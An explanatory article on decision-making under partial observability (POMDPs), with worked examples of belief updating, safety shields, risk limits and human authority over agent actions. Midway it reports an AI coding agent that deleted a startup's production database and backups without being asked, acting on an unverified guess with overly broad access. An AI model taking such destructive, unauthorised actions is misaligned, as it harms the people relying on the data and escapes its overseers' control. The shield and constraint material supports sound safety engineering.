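# Restricted actions and human authority in AI decisions made on incomplete information

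## How an agent decides when it cannot see the whole situation

An AI agent is a program that takes actions to complete a task, such as one that drives a robot through an office building or a language model that can access a company's files and run commands on them. Such an agent usually sees only part of what matters. The robot may mistake one corridor for another in its camera images, and the language model has read only the documents it opened. The people who own the building or the files also limit what the agent does. They rule out some actions and may keep the final decision on a particular step for themselves.

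Researchers have studied how to choose well on incomplete information since the 1960s. Åström (1965) described the general framework in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Operations researchers developed it further and named it the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) then brought it into AI in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, which opens with the example of a robot finding its way through office hallways.

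### The model and its parts

Suppose, for example, that an agent is clearing out storage and finds an old dataset. It does not know whether anything still uses the data. Based on similar datasets, it starts with a 0.9 probability that this one is unused. It can check the access log, which is right 80% of the time whether or not the dataset is in use. (The log can miss a program that reads the data by another route, and it can show irrelevant activity from a backup tool.) Deleting the dataset has a reward of +1 if it is unused, for the storage saved, and -50 if it is in use. Keeping it has a reward of 0.

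The state is the set of facts that determine what an action will lead to. Here the only such fact is whether the dataset is in use. An observation is what the agent sees of the state, and it may be incomplete or wrong. Partial observability means that the agent's observations are not enough to determine the state. The payoff, which most papers call the reward, is a number that measures how good an action's result is. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible history of observations and actions.

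If the agent could see the state, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and the payoff depend only on the current state and the action, so nothing further back adds any information. Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP as a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot observe the current state, and they write it as a tuple of six items, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

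- S is the set of states: unused, in use.
- A is the set of actions: check the log, delete, keep.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Checking the log leaves the dataset as it was, so for that action T puts probability 1 on no change.
- R(s, a) is the payoff for taking action a in state s, such as -50 for deleting a dataset in use.
- Ω is the set of possible observations: a clean log, or a log that shows activity.
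- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of seeing observation o after action a has led to state s′. For a clean log it is 0.8 if the dataset is unused and 0.2 if it is in use.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) adds two more items to the tuple. These are the starting belief (here 0.9 and 0.1) and a discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later payoffs when a process has no fixed end. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected total payoff.

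### Updating a belief

An agent that cannot see the state can still hold a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible states given what it has seen and done. Write b(s) for the probability of state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

For each state s that the world might have been in, the sum multiplies the old probability b(s) by the chance that the action led from s to s′, then adds the results. This gives the probability of s′ before accounting for the new observation. The factor O(s′, a, o) then weights that probability by how likely the observation would be if the world were in s′. Dividing by Pr(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

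Suppose the agent checks the log and finds it clean. Checking doesn't change the dataset, so the sum still gives 0.1 for "in use" and 0.9 for "unused". A clean log has probability 0.2 if the dataset is in use and 0.8 if it is unused. Multiplying gives 0.02 and 0.72, which add up to 0.74, so the probability that the dataset is in use falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or 1/37. A second clean check lowers it to 1/145.

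| Log checks so far | Probability that the dataset is in use | Average payoff of deleting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/10 | -4.10 |
| One clean | 1/37 (about 0.027) | -0.38 |
| Two clean | 1/145 (about 0.007) | +0.65 |
| Three clean | 1/577 (about 0.002) | +0.91 |
| One showing activity | 4/13 (about 0.31) | -14.69 |

The last column follows from the payoffs. If p is the probability that the dataset is in use, deleting has an average payoff of (1 - p) - 50p = 1 - 51p, and keeping has a payoff of 0. Deleting is therefore better only when p is below 1/51, or about 0.0196, and one clean check does not lower p that far.

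These beliefs are only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate them. The calculation treats the checks as independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Reading the same log file three times counts as one check, so it leaves the probability at 1/37, where keeping is still the better choice. The starting estimate also matters. If it had been 0.3 instead of 0.1, two clean checks would leave p at about 0.026, which is also too high to delete.

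The sum over T, the prediction step, has no effect in this example, but it is needed when the world can change between steps. If two clean checks have brought p down to 1/145 by evening, and 2% of unused datasets gain a new user overnight, then by morning p is about 0.027. That is roughly where it stood after a single check, and deletion is no longer the better action. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that omitting the prediction step gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change, and report that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper omitted it by mistake.

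### Why the last observation is not enough

A simpler agent would keep no belief and react only to what it saw last. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this would make their robot do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Choosing at random among several actions helps a little by keeping the robot from getting stuck in loops, but behaving well takes memory. For example, suppose two agents deciding whether to delete the dataset have each just seen a clean log. One also saw a clean log before that, so p is 1/145 and it should delete the dataset. The other saw activity before that. Because the check is equally reliable in both directions, its two results cancel, so p is back at 1/10 and it should keep the dataset.

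So the best action can depend on the entire history, but only through the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic because, once the agent has computed it correctly, further detail about past actions and observations adds no information about the current state. In the dataset case, the belief amounts to a tally. Deleting is worthwhile once clean results outnumber results showing activity by two, regardless of their order.

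The agent needs the whole belief, not only the likeliest state. Before any check, "unused" is the likeliest state, by nine to one, but an agent that treated it as certain would lose 4.1 on average.

Beliefs also explain why an agent would make the effort to gather information. In a POMDP, any action may change the world, reveal something about it, or both, so actions that gather information need no separate category. Suppose log checks don't reduce the payoff. An agent that may run only one check gains nothing from it, since it will keep the dataset whatever the check shows. With two checks, it can delete the dataset when both are clean, and its average payoff rises from 0 to 0.376. (The dataset is unused and both checks are clean with probability 0.576; it is in use and both are clean with probability 0.004, in which case deleting it loses 50.) An agent that planned only one check ahead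 would see no reason to start. Asking a person can enter the model in the same way, as an action that yields an observation but reduces the payoff.

The tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain policies, is similar. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward, loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens for the tiger. Listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. When many steps remain, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the required difference grows to five.

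### Why exact planning is intractable

With two states and a few steps, a person can find the best policy on paper, but the number of candidate plans grows very fast as steps are added. Kaelbling and colleagues represent a plan as a tree, with an action at the root, a branch for each observation that might follow, another action at the end of each branch, and so on. With three actions and two observations, as in the dataset case, there are 27 plans of two steps, 2,187 of three, more than 14 million of four and over 600 trillion of five, if every action stays available throughout. An algorithm can discard most of these trees because they are never the best choice for any belief, but the exact method in the 1998 paper still became impractical at more than about 15 states and 15 observations.

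Better algorithms will probably not remove the difficulty. When the agent sees the state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state. It is then as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so a fast general method is even less likely than one for the well-known NP-complete problems. They also showed that even unlimited computation beforehand would most likely not allow an efficient program to carry out the best policy as events unfold. These results concern a fixed number of steps. For processes without an end, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan succeeds with more than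 a given probability.

All of this describes the worst case, and much recent work looks for conditions that exclude it. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) distinguish two sources of the difficulty. The first is the "curse of history", in which the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Replacing histories with beliefs leads to the second, the "curse of dimensionality", because a fine enough grid over all possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states.

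A common remedy is to plan using only a window of recent actions and observations. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that the resulting error shrinks geometrically as the window gets longer, if the influence of the past on the current belief fades at a steady rate. Many practical situations lack that property. A year-old message that the annual audit uses the dataset should count for more than ten clean log checks from this week, but a window of ten checks drops the message.

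Dobson and colleagues drop the assumption that the past fades and instead require that some rule can guess the state from a single observation, with at least a fixed probability of being right whatever the state is. The log check meets this condition with a probability of 0.8, using the rule that a clean log means "unused" and activity means "in use". Over a long enough stretch, the guess has almost certainly been right at least once. If the planner were told when, it could compute the exact belief from that point on. Since that moment is unknown, the planner keeps a probability distribution over the possible moments. This method finds a policy as close to the best as one likes in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. The guarantee weakens quickly as observations get less informative, because the probability of a right guess is in the denominator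 of an exponent. With a thousand possible states and an observation that reveals nothing, a blind guess is right one time in a thousand, and the guarantee is of no practical use.

### Agents built on language models

Most current agents run on language models, which do not carry out the update above explicitly. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe the usual design as a policy that maps a growing text log of past actions and observations to the next action. Two logs that justify the same belief can then lead to different actions just because their order or wording differs. They instead use a separate module to compute the Bayesian belief and pass only that to the model, in place of the log. They tested it on the tiger problem and on a simulated network attack, against six alternatives, one of which had the model track its uncertainty in plain words. The module improved payoffs, the accuracy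 of the beliefs and the consistency of the decisions. However, it needs the transition and observation probabilities as inputs, and a real storage system does not come with known values such as 0.9 and 0.8.

Other designs leave the language model to form the belief itself. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains two models together, one that maintains a list of written claims with verbal labels of how likely each is, and one that acts on the list. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the belief is a field that the model fills in at every step. The update resembles Bayes' rule in form but uses no explicit likelihoods, and the model sees the full history when it chooses its actions. When such an agent reports that it is 99% sure, that figure may be far from what the evidence supports. The beliefs in the dataset example are best read as what an agent with correct numbers would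 conclude.

### Three separate questions

Solving a POMDP means finding the action in a given set A with the highest expected payoff. The POMDP does not determine the agent's permitted actions, the ones it may choose from at a given moment, which somebody other than the agent often decides.

Giving a forbidden action a very large penalty is not the same as removing it from the agent's options. In the dataset case, even if the loss from deleting a dataset in use rises from 50 to one million, nine independent clean checks in a row still make deletion the better action. Enough evidence can outweigh any finite penalty, and the evidence may be wrong in ways that the model leaves out. If deletion is not a permitted action, the agent will not choose it however many checks come back clean. Designers can restrict the permitted actions with a shield, a computed filter that removes every action that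 could lead to a forbidden state. Alternatively, they can leave the permitted actions unchanged and limit the average harm that a policy may cause.

Authority is the right to decide whether a proposed action goes ahead. *Reconstructive Authority Model* (2026) separates the yes-or-no question of whether a system may act at all from the POMDP's search for the best policy under uncertainty. Better evidence does not settle whether an agent has authority. After three clean checks, the chance that the dataset is in use is 1/577, but the dataset may still belong to another team. As *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) puts it, "a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make". A general permission does not settle the question either. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats standing permission for a type of action as less than full authorization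 of a particular request, so an agent that is generally allowed to delete files can still need approval to delete a particular one.

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it did this with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, and customers lost reservations and new signups. Nobody had asked for the deletion. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reported that the agent could carry it out because its access tokens had broad permissions across environments. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a staging volume, a copy for testing, and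 had not verified this. An account that a model writes after the fact is weak evidence of what produced the action, but the agent could have checked whether the volume was used only for staging. Crane put more weight on the systems around the model, because one call could wipe a volume together with its backups and Railway's interface required no confirmation.

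## Blocking unsafe actions in advance

The most direct way to stop an agent from deleting data that somebody needs is to remove deletion from the actions it can choose. Engineers call this action masking. Before each choice, the software around the agent blocks some actions, and the agent picks the best of those that remain. A fixed list of blocked actions is enough in some cases, and permission rules in deployed software often take this form. For example, an agent that clears out storage never needs to transfer money, so its designers can block transfers permanently.

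A fixed list fails when an action is harmless in one state and harmful in another, and the agent cannot see which state it is in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of switching on a light, which is useful and safe except when there is a gas leak. Deleting the old dataset is likewise safe unless the dataset is still in use. If the list forbids deletion, the agent can never free storage. If the list permits deletion, the agent may delete the dataset after two clean log checks, when the probability that it is in use is 1/145, but also after a check that shows activity, when the probability is 4/13. The permitted actions therefore have to depend on what the agent has seen and done so far, and a shield recomputes them at every step.

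### Tracking which states are still possible

The strictest kind of shield needs less information than a full belief. It uses only the belief support, which is the set of states that have a probability above zero. In the dataset case, the support at the start is {unused, in use}. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, describe how to update it. After action a and observation o, the old support B gives way to a new support B′:

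B′ = all states s′ such that O(s′, a, o) > 0 and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for at least one s in B

This is the belief update with the sizes of the probabilities left out. It requires the transition graph, which lists the states that each action can lead to from each state, and a list of the observations that can occur in each state, but not how often any of these happen. That helps in practice because the people who run a system often know what can go wrong without knowing how likely each failure is.

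Suppose a robot stands in a row of numbered cells and knows only that it is in cell 1 or cell 4. A step to the right moves it one cell, or two if it slips, so after one step it may be in cell 2, 3, 5 or 6. If it then detects a blue floor, and only cells 2 and 6 are blue, the support (the set of cells it may be in) shrinks to {2, 6}.

In the dataset case, the support never shrinks. A clean log has probability 0.2 even when the dataset is in use, so "in use" is still possible after any number of clean checks. If the log never missed a real user, that probability would be 0, and a single clean check would reduce the support to {unused}.

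### States that are safe now and states that can stay safe

Designers specify what a shield must prevent by naming a set of forbidden states. The "avoid" requirement is that the probability of ever entering one of them is zero. In the dataset example, the model needs a third state, "lost", which it enters when the agent deletes a dataset that is in use.

Some states are safe now but make later harm unavoidable, so checking that the next state is not forbidden is not enough. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines the safe set as the states that satisfy every constraint now, and the feasible set as the states from which a given policy continues to satisfy every constraint at all later times, with probability 1. The car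 is in the safe set but not in the feasible set.

A shield has to work with any policy the agent might follow, so it relies on a related set, which Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) call a winning region in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. It consists of belief supports from which at least one policy satisfies the requirement for ever. To find the largest such region for an avoid requirement, a program can start with every support that contains no forbidden state. It then removes each support from which every action might lead, after some observation, to a support outside the remaining set, and repeats this step until there are none left to remove. The shield permits an action only if every support that could follow lies inside the region.

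For example, suppose the agent can also move the dataset to a bin that the storage system empties at midnight, and only permanent loss counts as forbidden. Moving the dataset does not itself destroy it, but if only an administrator can restore files from the bin, the agent can no longer prevent the loss after the move, so the shield blocks it. If the agent can restore files itself, the shield permits the move. As midnight approaches, the agent still cannot rule out that the dataset is in use, so restoring it becomes the only permitted action.

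Junges and colleagues also show that two beliefs with the same support are either both in the winning region or both outside it, because the requirement allows no risk. If deletion can lead from "in use" to "lost", the probability of loss is above zero whether the agent assigns "in use" a probability of 1/10 or 1/577.

An agent can usually satisfy a requirement to avoid unsafe states by doing nothing, and Carr and colleagues noted in 2022 that a shield that enforces only avoidance may even block every action. They therefore add a set of goal states that the agent must reach with probability 1, which also keeps it out of dead ends. The shield guarantees that the goal stays reachable but cannot push the agent towards it. The agent eventually reaches the goal if it keeps trying all the permitted actions.

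### Why shields take so long to compute

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, which is 1,023 for 10 states and about 37 billion billion for 65. Observations rule out many of these sets, but not enough to make the problem easy in general. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows that deciding whether an agent can stay safe with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows exponentially with the size of the model, and that every other problem solvable in exponential time reduces to it. Some of those problems provably need more than polynomial time, so no fast general method exists. (For planning in POMDPs, the lack of a fast general method is only a very plausible conjecture.) The paper also shows that a safe policy may need an exponential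 amount of memory.

In 2025, Carr and colleagues reduced the computation needed by splitting the model into parts, such as the quadrants of a maze. Each part contains its own states and, as a border, the outside states that one step can lead to. Within a part's model, an agent that reaches a border state stays there. A program can compute the shields for the parts in parallel. As the agent acts, the method tracks a separate support for each part, and the agent may take an action only if every part's shield permits it. Carr and colleagues prove that this keeps the agent out of every forbidden state, as long as the parts together cover all states and all possible starting points. A part in which the agent never starts has no starting support of its own, so they give it one that includes the states of neighbouring parts from which the agent might enter.

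They tested the method in four simulated grid worlds. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a maze with hidden traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each step will take it. In Refuel, a rover with unreliable position and battery sensors has to cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of power. In Evade, an agent with limited vision must get to a door before a faster robot catches it, and in Intercept it must catch a robot before that robot leaves the grid. The table shows how long it took to compute a shield. A dash means the computation had not finished after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

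| Environment | States in the full model | Seconds for the full model | Seconds in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 | 55 |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | – | 1,605 |
| Evade, grid size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Refuel, grid size 16 | 4,609 | – | 860 |
| Intercept, grid size 16 | 49,235 | – | 4,601 |

The paper describes this as a gain of two orders of magnitude in environment size, but the sizes it lists show a smaller gain. The largest full model the older method handled has 10,368 states. The largest one the new method handled, among those with listed sizes, has 49,235, about five times as many. The researchers chose the parts by hand to fit each grid's layout and leave automatic splitting to future work.

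The second test was whether shields help agents learn. The agents used five common algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. Agents without a shield entered forbidden states 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterwards. They succeeded in 25% of runs during training and 40% afterwards. Agents with either kind of shield never entered a forbidden state. Those with a shield for the full model succeeded in 90% of runs during training, and those with shields for the parts succeeded in 75%. After training, both groups succeeded in 95%.

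The gain in success rate is more informative than the zeros. In these environments a learner earns a reward only at the end of a long path, and a shield keeps it from wasting most of its attempts on early failures. The zeros follow from the proof because the simulator and the shield used the same transition graph, so they confirm that the software works but can't show what happens when the graph is wrong.

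### What the guarantee assumes

According to Carr and colleagues (2022), if the agent only has to avoid forbidden states, the graph must contain every transition that happens in reality, but it may also contain some that never do. Extra transitions make the shield more cautious than necessary, while a missing one voids the guarantee. If the agent must also reach a goal, the graph has to match reality exactly, because the only path to the goal in the graph might depend on a transition that never happens.

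The PocketOS deletion shows how easily a model can lack a transition. Suppose an engineer had modelled the call that wiped the volume and its backups as deleting only the volume. A shield that forbids only losing both would have allowed the call, even though the mathematics behind the shield was correct.

### The dataset under a strict shield and under a 5% rule

In the dataset example, a strict shield never permits deletion, because the probability that the dataset is in use never reaches zero. The agent keeps the dataset and earns 0, whereas an agent that may check twice and then delete earns 0.376 on average. A designer who finds this too cautious can permit an action whenever the probability of harm at that step is below a threshold, such as 5%.

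| Log checks so far | Probability that the dataset is in use | Strict shield | 5% rule | Average payoff of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/10 | blocks | blocks | -4.10 |
| One showing activity | 4/13 | blocks | blocks | -14.69 |
| One clean | 1/37 | blocks | permits | -0.38 |
| Two clean | 1/145 | blocks | permits | +0.65 |

After one clean check, the 5% rule permits a deletion that loses 0.38 on average. A 5% threshold suits a harm 19 times as large as the gain, because a 95% chance of gaining 1 then balances a 5% chance of losing 19. Here the harm is 50 times as large as the gain, so the matching threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%.

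An agent that maximises the payoff would not delete at 1/37, even though the rule permits it, and would check the log again instead. The rule causes harm when the agent has the wrong payoffs, for example because its designers reward it only for the storage it frees. A shield is meant to restrain this kind of agent, which deletes as soon as it can.

The threshold rule also depends on the probabilities, which the belief support ignores, so it is only as reliable as the values 0.9 and 0.8. If the starting probability that the dataset is in use were 0.3, the rule would still block the deletion after one clean check.

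### How small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each step does not limit the total risk. If the agent deletes 100 datasets, each with an independent 1/37 probability of being in use, every deletion passes the 5% rule, but the probability that at least one destroys data in use is about 94%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured the same effect in agents that can see the state. One of their tests simulates a device that serves requests until its battery runs out. Without a shield, an agent that ignored safety reached a forbidden state with a probability of 47.9%. They set a 1% limit on total risk and added a standard shield, which judges each step separately. The shield blocked nothing, so the risk stayed at 47.9%.

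They also prove that no shield can fully solve this. Suppose the total risk must not exceed 50%, and chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and one that certainly causes harm. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one room, whichever it is, has a total risk of exactly 50%, which is within the limit. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy must therefore permit the harmful action in both rooms, but an agent that takes it in both is certain to cause harm. This happens because a shield can only act on the path the agent has taken, while the total risk also depends on what the agent would have done on the others. If the limit is zero, the conflict disappears, which is why a strict shield can be both safe and no more restrictive than necessary.

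If the limit on risk is above zero, somebody has to decide in advance where the agent may take risks. Heck and colleagues start from the strict shield and add choices from logged runs one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the total limit. The order matters because a low-value choice added early can use up the allowed risk and rule out a better one later. In a simulated drone delivery with a limit of 20%, the resulting shield permitted 65.6% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety, compared with 20.7% under the strict shield, and held the risk to 20.0%. Another approach limits the average harm of a whole policy and does not filter single actions.

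No algorithm can check a total limit in every case when the agent cannot see the state and the process has no end. But *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that exponential time is enough for a class of problems in which the agent repeatedly learns the exact state.

### Guarantees when the model is an estimate

The error rates in the dataset example would have to come from tests. Suppose an engineer ran the log check on 20 datasets known to be in use and 20 known to be unused, and it was right 16 times in each group. The estimated accuracy is 80% for each group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. If the true accuracy is at the low end for both groups, one clean check leaves a probability of about 0.079 that the dataset is in use. A cautious rule that requires this worst-case probability to be below 5% therefore blocks deletion. With 100 datasets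 in each group and 80 correct results in each, the interval narrows to between about 71% and 87%, the worst-case probability falls to about 0.044, and the rule permits deletion.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield on this principle. It keeps the whole range of beliefs consistent with the test data and permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief in that range. The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and weakens quickly as that number grows. With a 95% threshold per step and no other source of risk, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

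One test of the interval shield used a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway, following the centre line with a camera. A strict shield based on the belief support blocked almost every run at the first step, because safety was not certain from any support. With settings that minimised failures, the interval shield let 25.5% of runs end in an unsafe state and left another 21.5% with no permitted action. A shield that relied on the point estimates left fewer runs with no permitted action (15.5%) but let more end in an unsafe state (35.5%).

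All of this assumes that the transitions are known. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the designers know the graph, meaning which transitions are possible, but not the probabilities. Its shield may be overcautious at first and permits more as the agent gathers data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers an unknown graph, if the designers can name a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1%, for example, 300 trials have at least a 95% chance of revealing a given transition. A rarer transition could stay hidden, so the method depends heavily on the minimum being correct.

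Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, need neither a graph nor any assumption about the form of the dynamics. Their method checks a whole policy before use instead of filtering its actions one by one. First, a neural network learns to predict the next state from recorded runs. The authors then compare its predictions with 1,000 further runs and find a margin of error that about 90% of runs stay within. This step is called conformal prediction. Its guarantee holds for new runs that come from the same source as the recorded ones, however poor the network is, since a poor network just gets a wider margin. Finally, they predict the path from each of 2,000 new starting points, draw the margin around every predicted state, and count the starting points from which no margin touches an unsafe state. If V of N starting points pass,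 then

probability of staying safe ≥ (V/N − √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

Here α, the share of runs that may leave the margin, is 0.1, and δ, which allows for an unlucky sample of starting points, is 0.05. Even if all 2,000 pass, these settings guarantee no more than about 83%.

The training procedure also rewards policies that are easy to verify. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the new method could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while none of the five competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. For simulated drones, two competitors had guarantees over similarly long periods, but only because their drones learned to stay almost still. In several tasks a competitor earned a higher reward than the new method but had a much worse safety record each time.

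The method assumes the agent sees the state, so it would not help with the dataset. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to what the agent perceives, replacing a single guess at the state with a set of possible states, and chooses the permitted actions for that set. Scarbro and Mangal included this shield in their taxiing tests. At the setting with the fewest failures, 12.5% of runs still ended in an unsafe state, and in 85.5% the shield left the aircraft with no permitted action.

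## Setting limits on expected harm

A strict shield often leaves an agent with nothing useful to do. A limit on the average harm or expense that its policy causes instead lets the agent take some risks. A POMDP with such a limit is called a constrained POMDP.

### Separate numbers for reward and cost

A constrained POMDP has a cost function C(s, a), which gives the harm or expense of taking action a in state s, and a limit ĉ. Ho and colleagues write the planning problem as

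maximise V_R(b₀) subject to V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ

Here b₀ is the starting belief, and V_R(b₀) and V_C(b₀) are the expected total reward and expected total cost of a policy that starts from it. In both totals, the reward or cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. There can be several cost functions, each with its own limit.

A designer could instead subtract the costs from the rewards, as the dataset example did by giving deletion of a dataset in use a payoff of -50. The designer must then decide how much reward would make up for a given cost, and a limit is often easier to state. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik, 2022) describes a model for breast cancer screening that maximises a patient's quality-adjusted years of life while limiting how many mammograms she has.

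The dataset example fits this form if deleting an unused dataset earns a reward of 1, while deleting one in use earns 0 and has a cost of 1. A policy's expected cost is then the probability that it deletes a dataset in use. Suppose the limit is 1% and the agent checks the log twice before it decides.

| Results of two checks | Probability that the dataset is in use | Reward gained by deleting in this case | Cost added by deleting in this case |
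|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1/145 | 0.576 | 0.004 |
| One clean, one showing activity | 1/10 | 0.288 | 0.032 |
| Both showing activity | 16/25 | 0.036 | 0.064 |

The last two columns already include how often each case occurs, so their values can be added across cases. An agent that deletes only after two clean checks has an expected reward of 0.576 and an expected cost of 0.004, well under the limit. If it also deletes after mixed results, the expected reward rises to 0.864, but the expected cost rises to 0.036, which is above the limit.

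### Putting a price on violations

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian method adds a number λ ≥ 0, called the Lagrange multiplier, and combines reward and cost in one expression:

L = V_R − λ × (V_C − ĉ)

The planner looks for the policy with the highest L when λ takes whatever value makes L lowest. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so the planner rejects that policy. If a policy stays under the limit, the worst λ is 0 and L equals the reward. The best value of L is therefore the best reward within the limit. The planner can also find the highest L for each λ, then choose the λ that makes this maximum lowest. This gives the same value if randomised policies are available and some policy stays strictly under the limit.

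This helps because, for any fixed λ, the problem is an ordinary POMDP in which each action has the reward R − λC. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses bisection to find the right λ, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In the dataset example, the agent deletes everything when λ = 0, and the expected harm is 0.1. When λ = 16, it deletes only after two clean checks, and the expected harm is 0.004. When λ = 8, it also deletes after mixed results, and the expected harm is 0.036. The search narrows to λ = 9, where the reward gained by deleting after mixed results exactly equals the penalty for the added harm (0.288 = 9 × 0.032).

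A limit therefore implies a penalty for losing a dataset, whether or not the person who set the limit had one in mind. The original payoff of -50 amounts to a fixed penalty of 50, under which the agent deletes only after two clean checks. At the margin, the 1% limit implies a penalty of only 9 units of storage, so it is less strict than it may sound. A limit of 0.4% would give the same policy as the penalty of 50.

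### Why the best policy may have to randomise

If the agent always acts the same way on the same evidence, no penalty weight makes its expected harm equal 0.01. The expected harm is 0.004 when the weight is just above 9 and 0.036 when it is just below 9. The best policy mixes these two behaviors by always deleting after two clean checks and deleting with probability 3/16 after mixed results. Its expected harm is 0.004 + 3/16 × 0.032 = 0.01, and its expected reward is 0.576 + 3/16 × 0.288 = 0.63.

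*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) restates the well-known result that, when the state is visible and there is a single limit, some optimal strategy is a random mix of two deterministic ones, each optimal for a different multiplier. Mixing helps because deterministic strategies produce only certain levels of expected harm, and the limit usually falls between two of them.

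Randomising can be hard to defend to the people it affects. An agent could delete one team's dataset and keep another's, even if the datasets and logs were identical. Helmeczi and colleagues note that doctors generally may not choose at random between treatments for identical patients. They therefore tested planners that had to find deterministic policies. Over a fixed number of steps, this requirement had little effect on reward for most problems but made the computation much slower. When the process had no end, it tended to lower the reward and hardly affected computing time.

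### A rover that ignores a warning

Ho and colleagues use a rover in a cave to show a more serious problem with limits on averages. The rover can take tunnel A, for a reward of 12, or a longer route, for a reward of 10. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rock damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. The longer route has a fixed cost of 5, which is also the limit on expected cost. If the rover approaches tunnel A, its sensor identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time. The rover can still turn away, but it then earns less than if it had taken the longer route from the start.

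The two readings are equally likely, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. After a reading of "rocky", the probability of rock is 0.8 and the expected cost of going in is 8. After a reading of "clear", they are 0.2 and 2. A rover that goes in after either reading has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is exactly the limit, and earns a reward of 12. This is the optimal policy, because every other policy within the limit earns less.

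The rover therefore drives into tunnel A even when its sensor indicates that the tunnel is probably rocky. Half the time, it proceeds with an expected cost of 8, above the limit of 5, although it could still turn away at a lower expected cost. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It follows from the problem statement, so even a perfect algorithm would not prevent it. Using only deterministic policies would not prevent it either, since the policy in this example is deterministic.

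The rover would also abandon its own plan if it planned again on the way. Suppose it replans after the "rocky" reading with the same limit of 5, since it has caused no harm yet. Going in now has an expected harm of 8, so the new plan is to turn away. The original plan allowed going in because the low harm in half of the cases offset the high harm in the other half. The "rocky" reading rules out the low-harm half, so the new calculation leaves it out.

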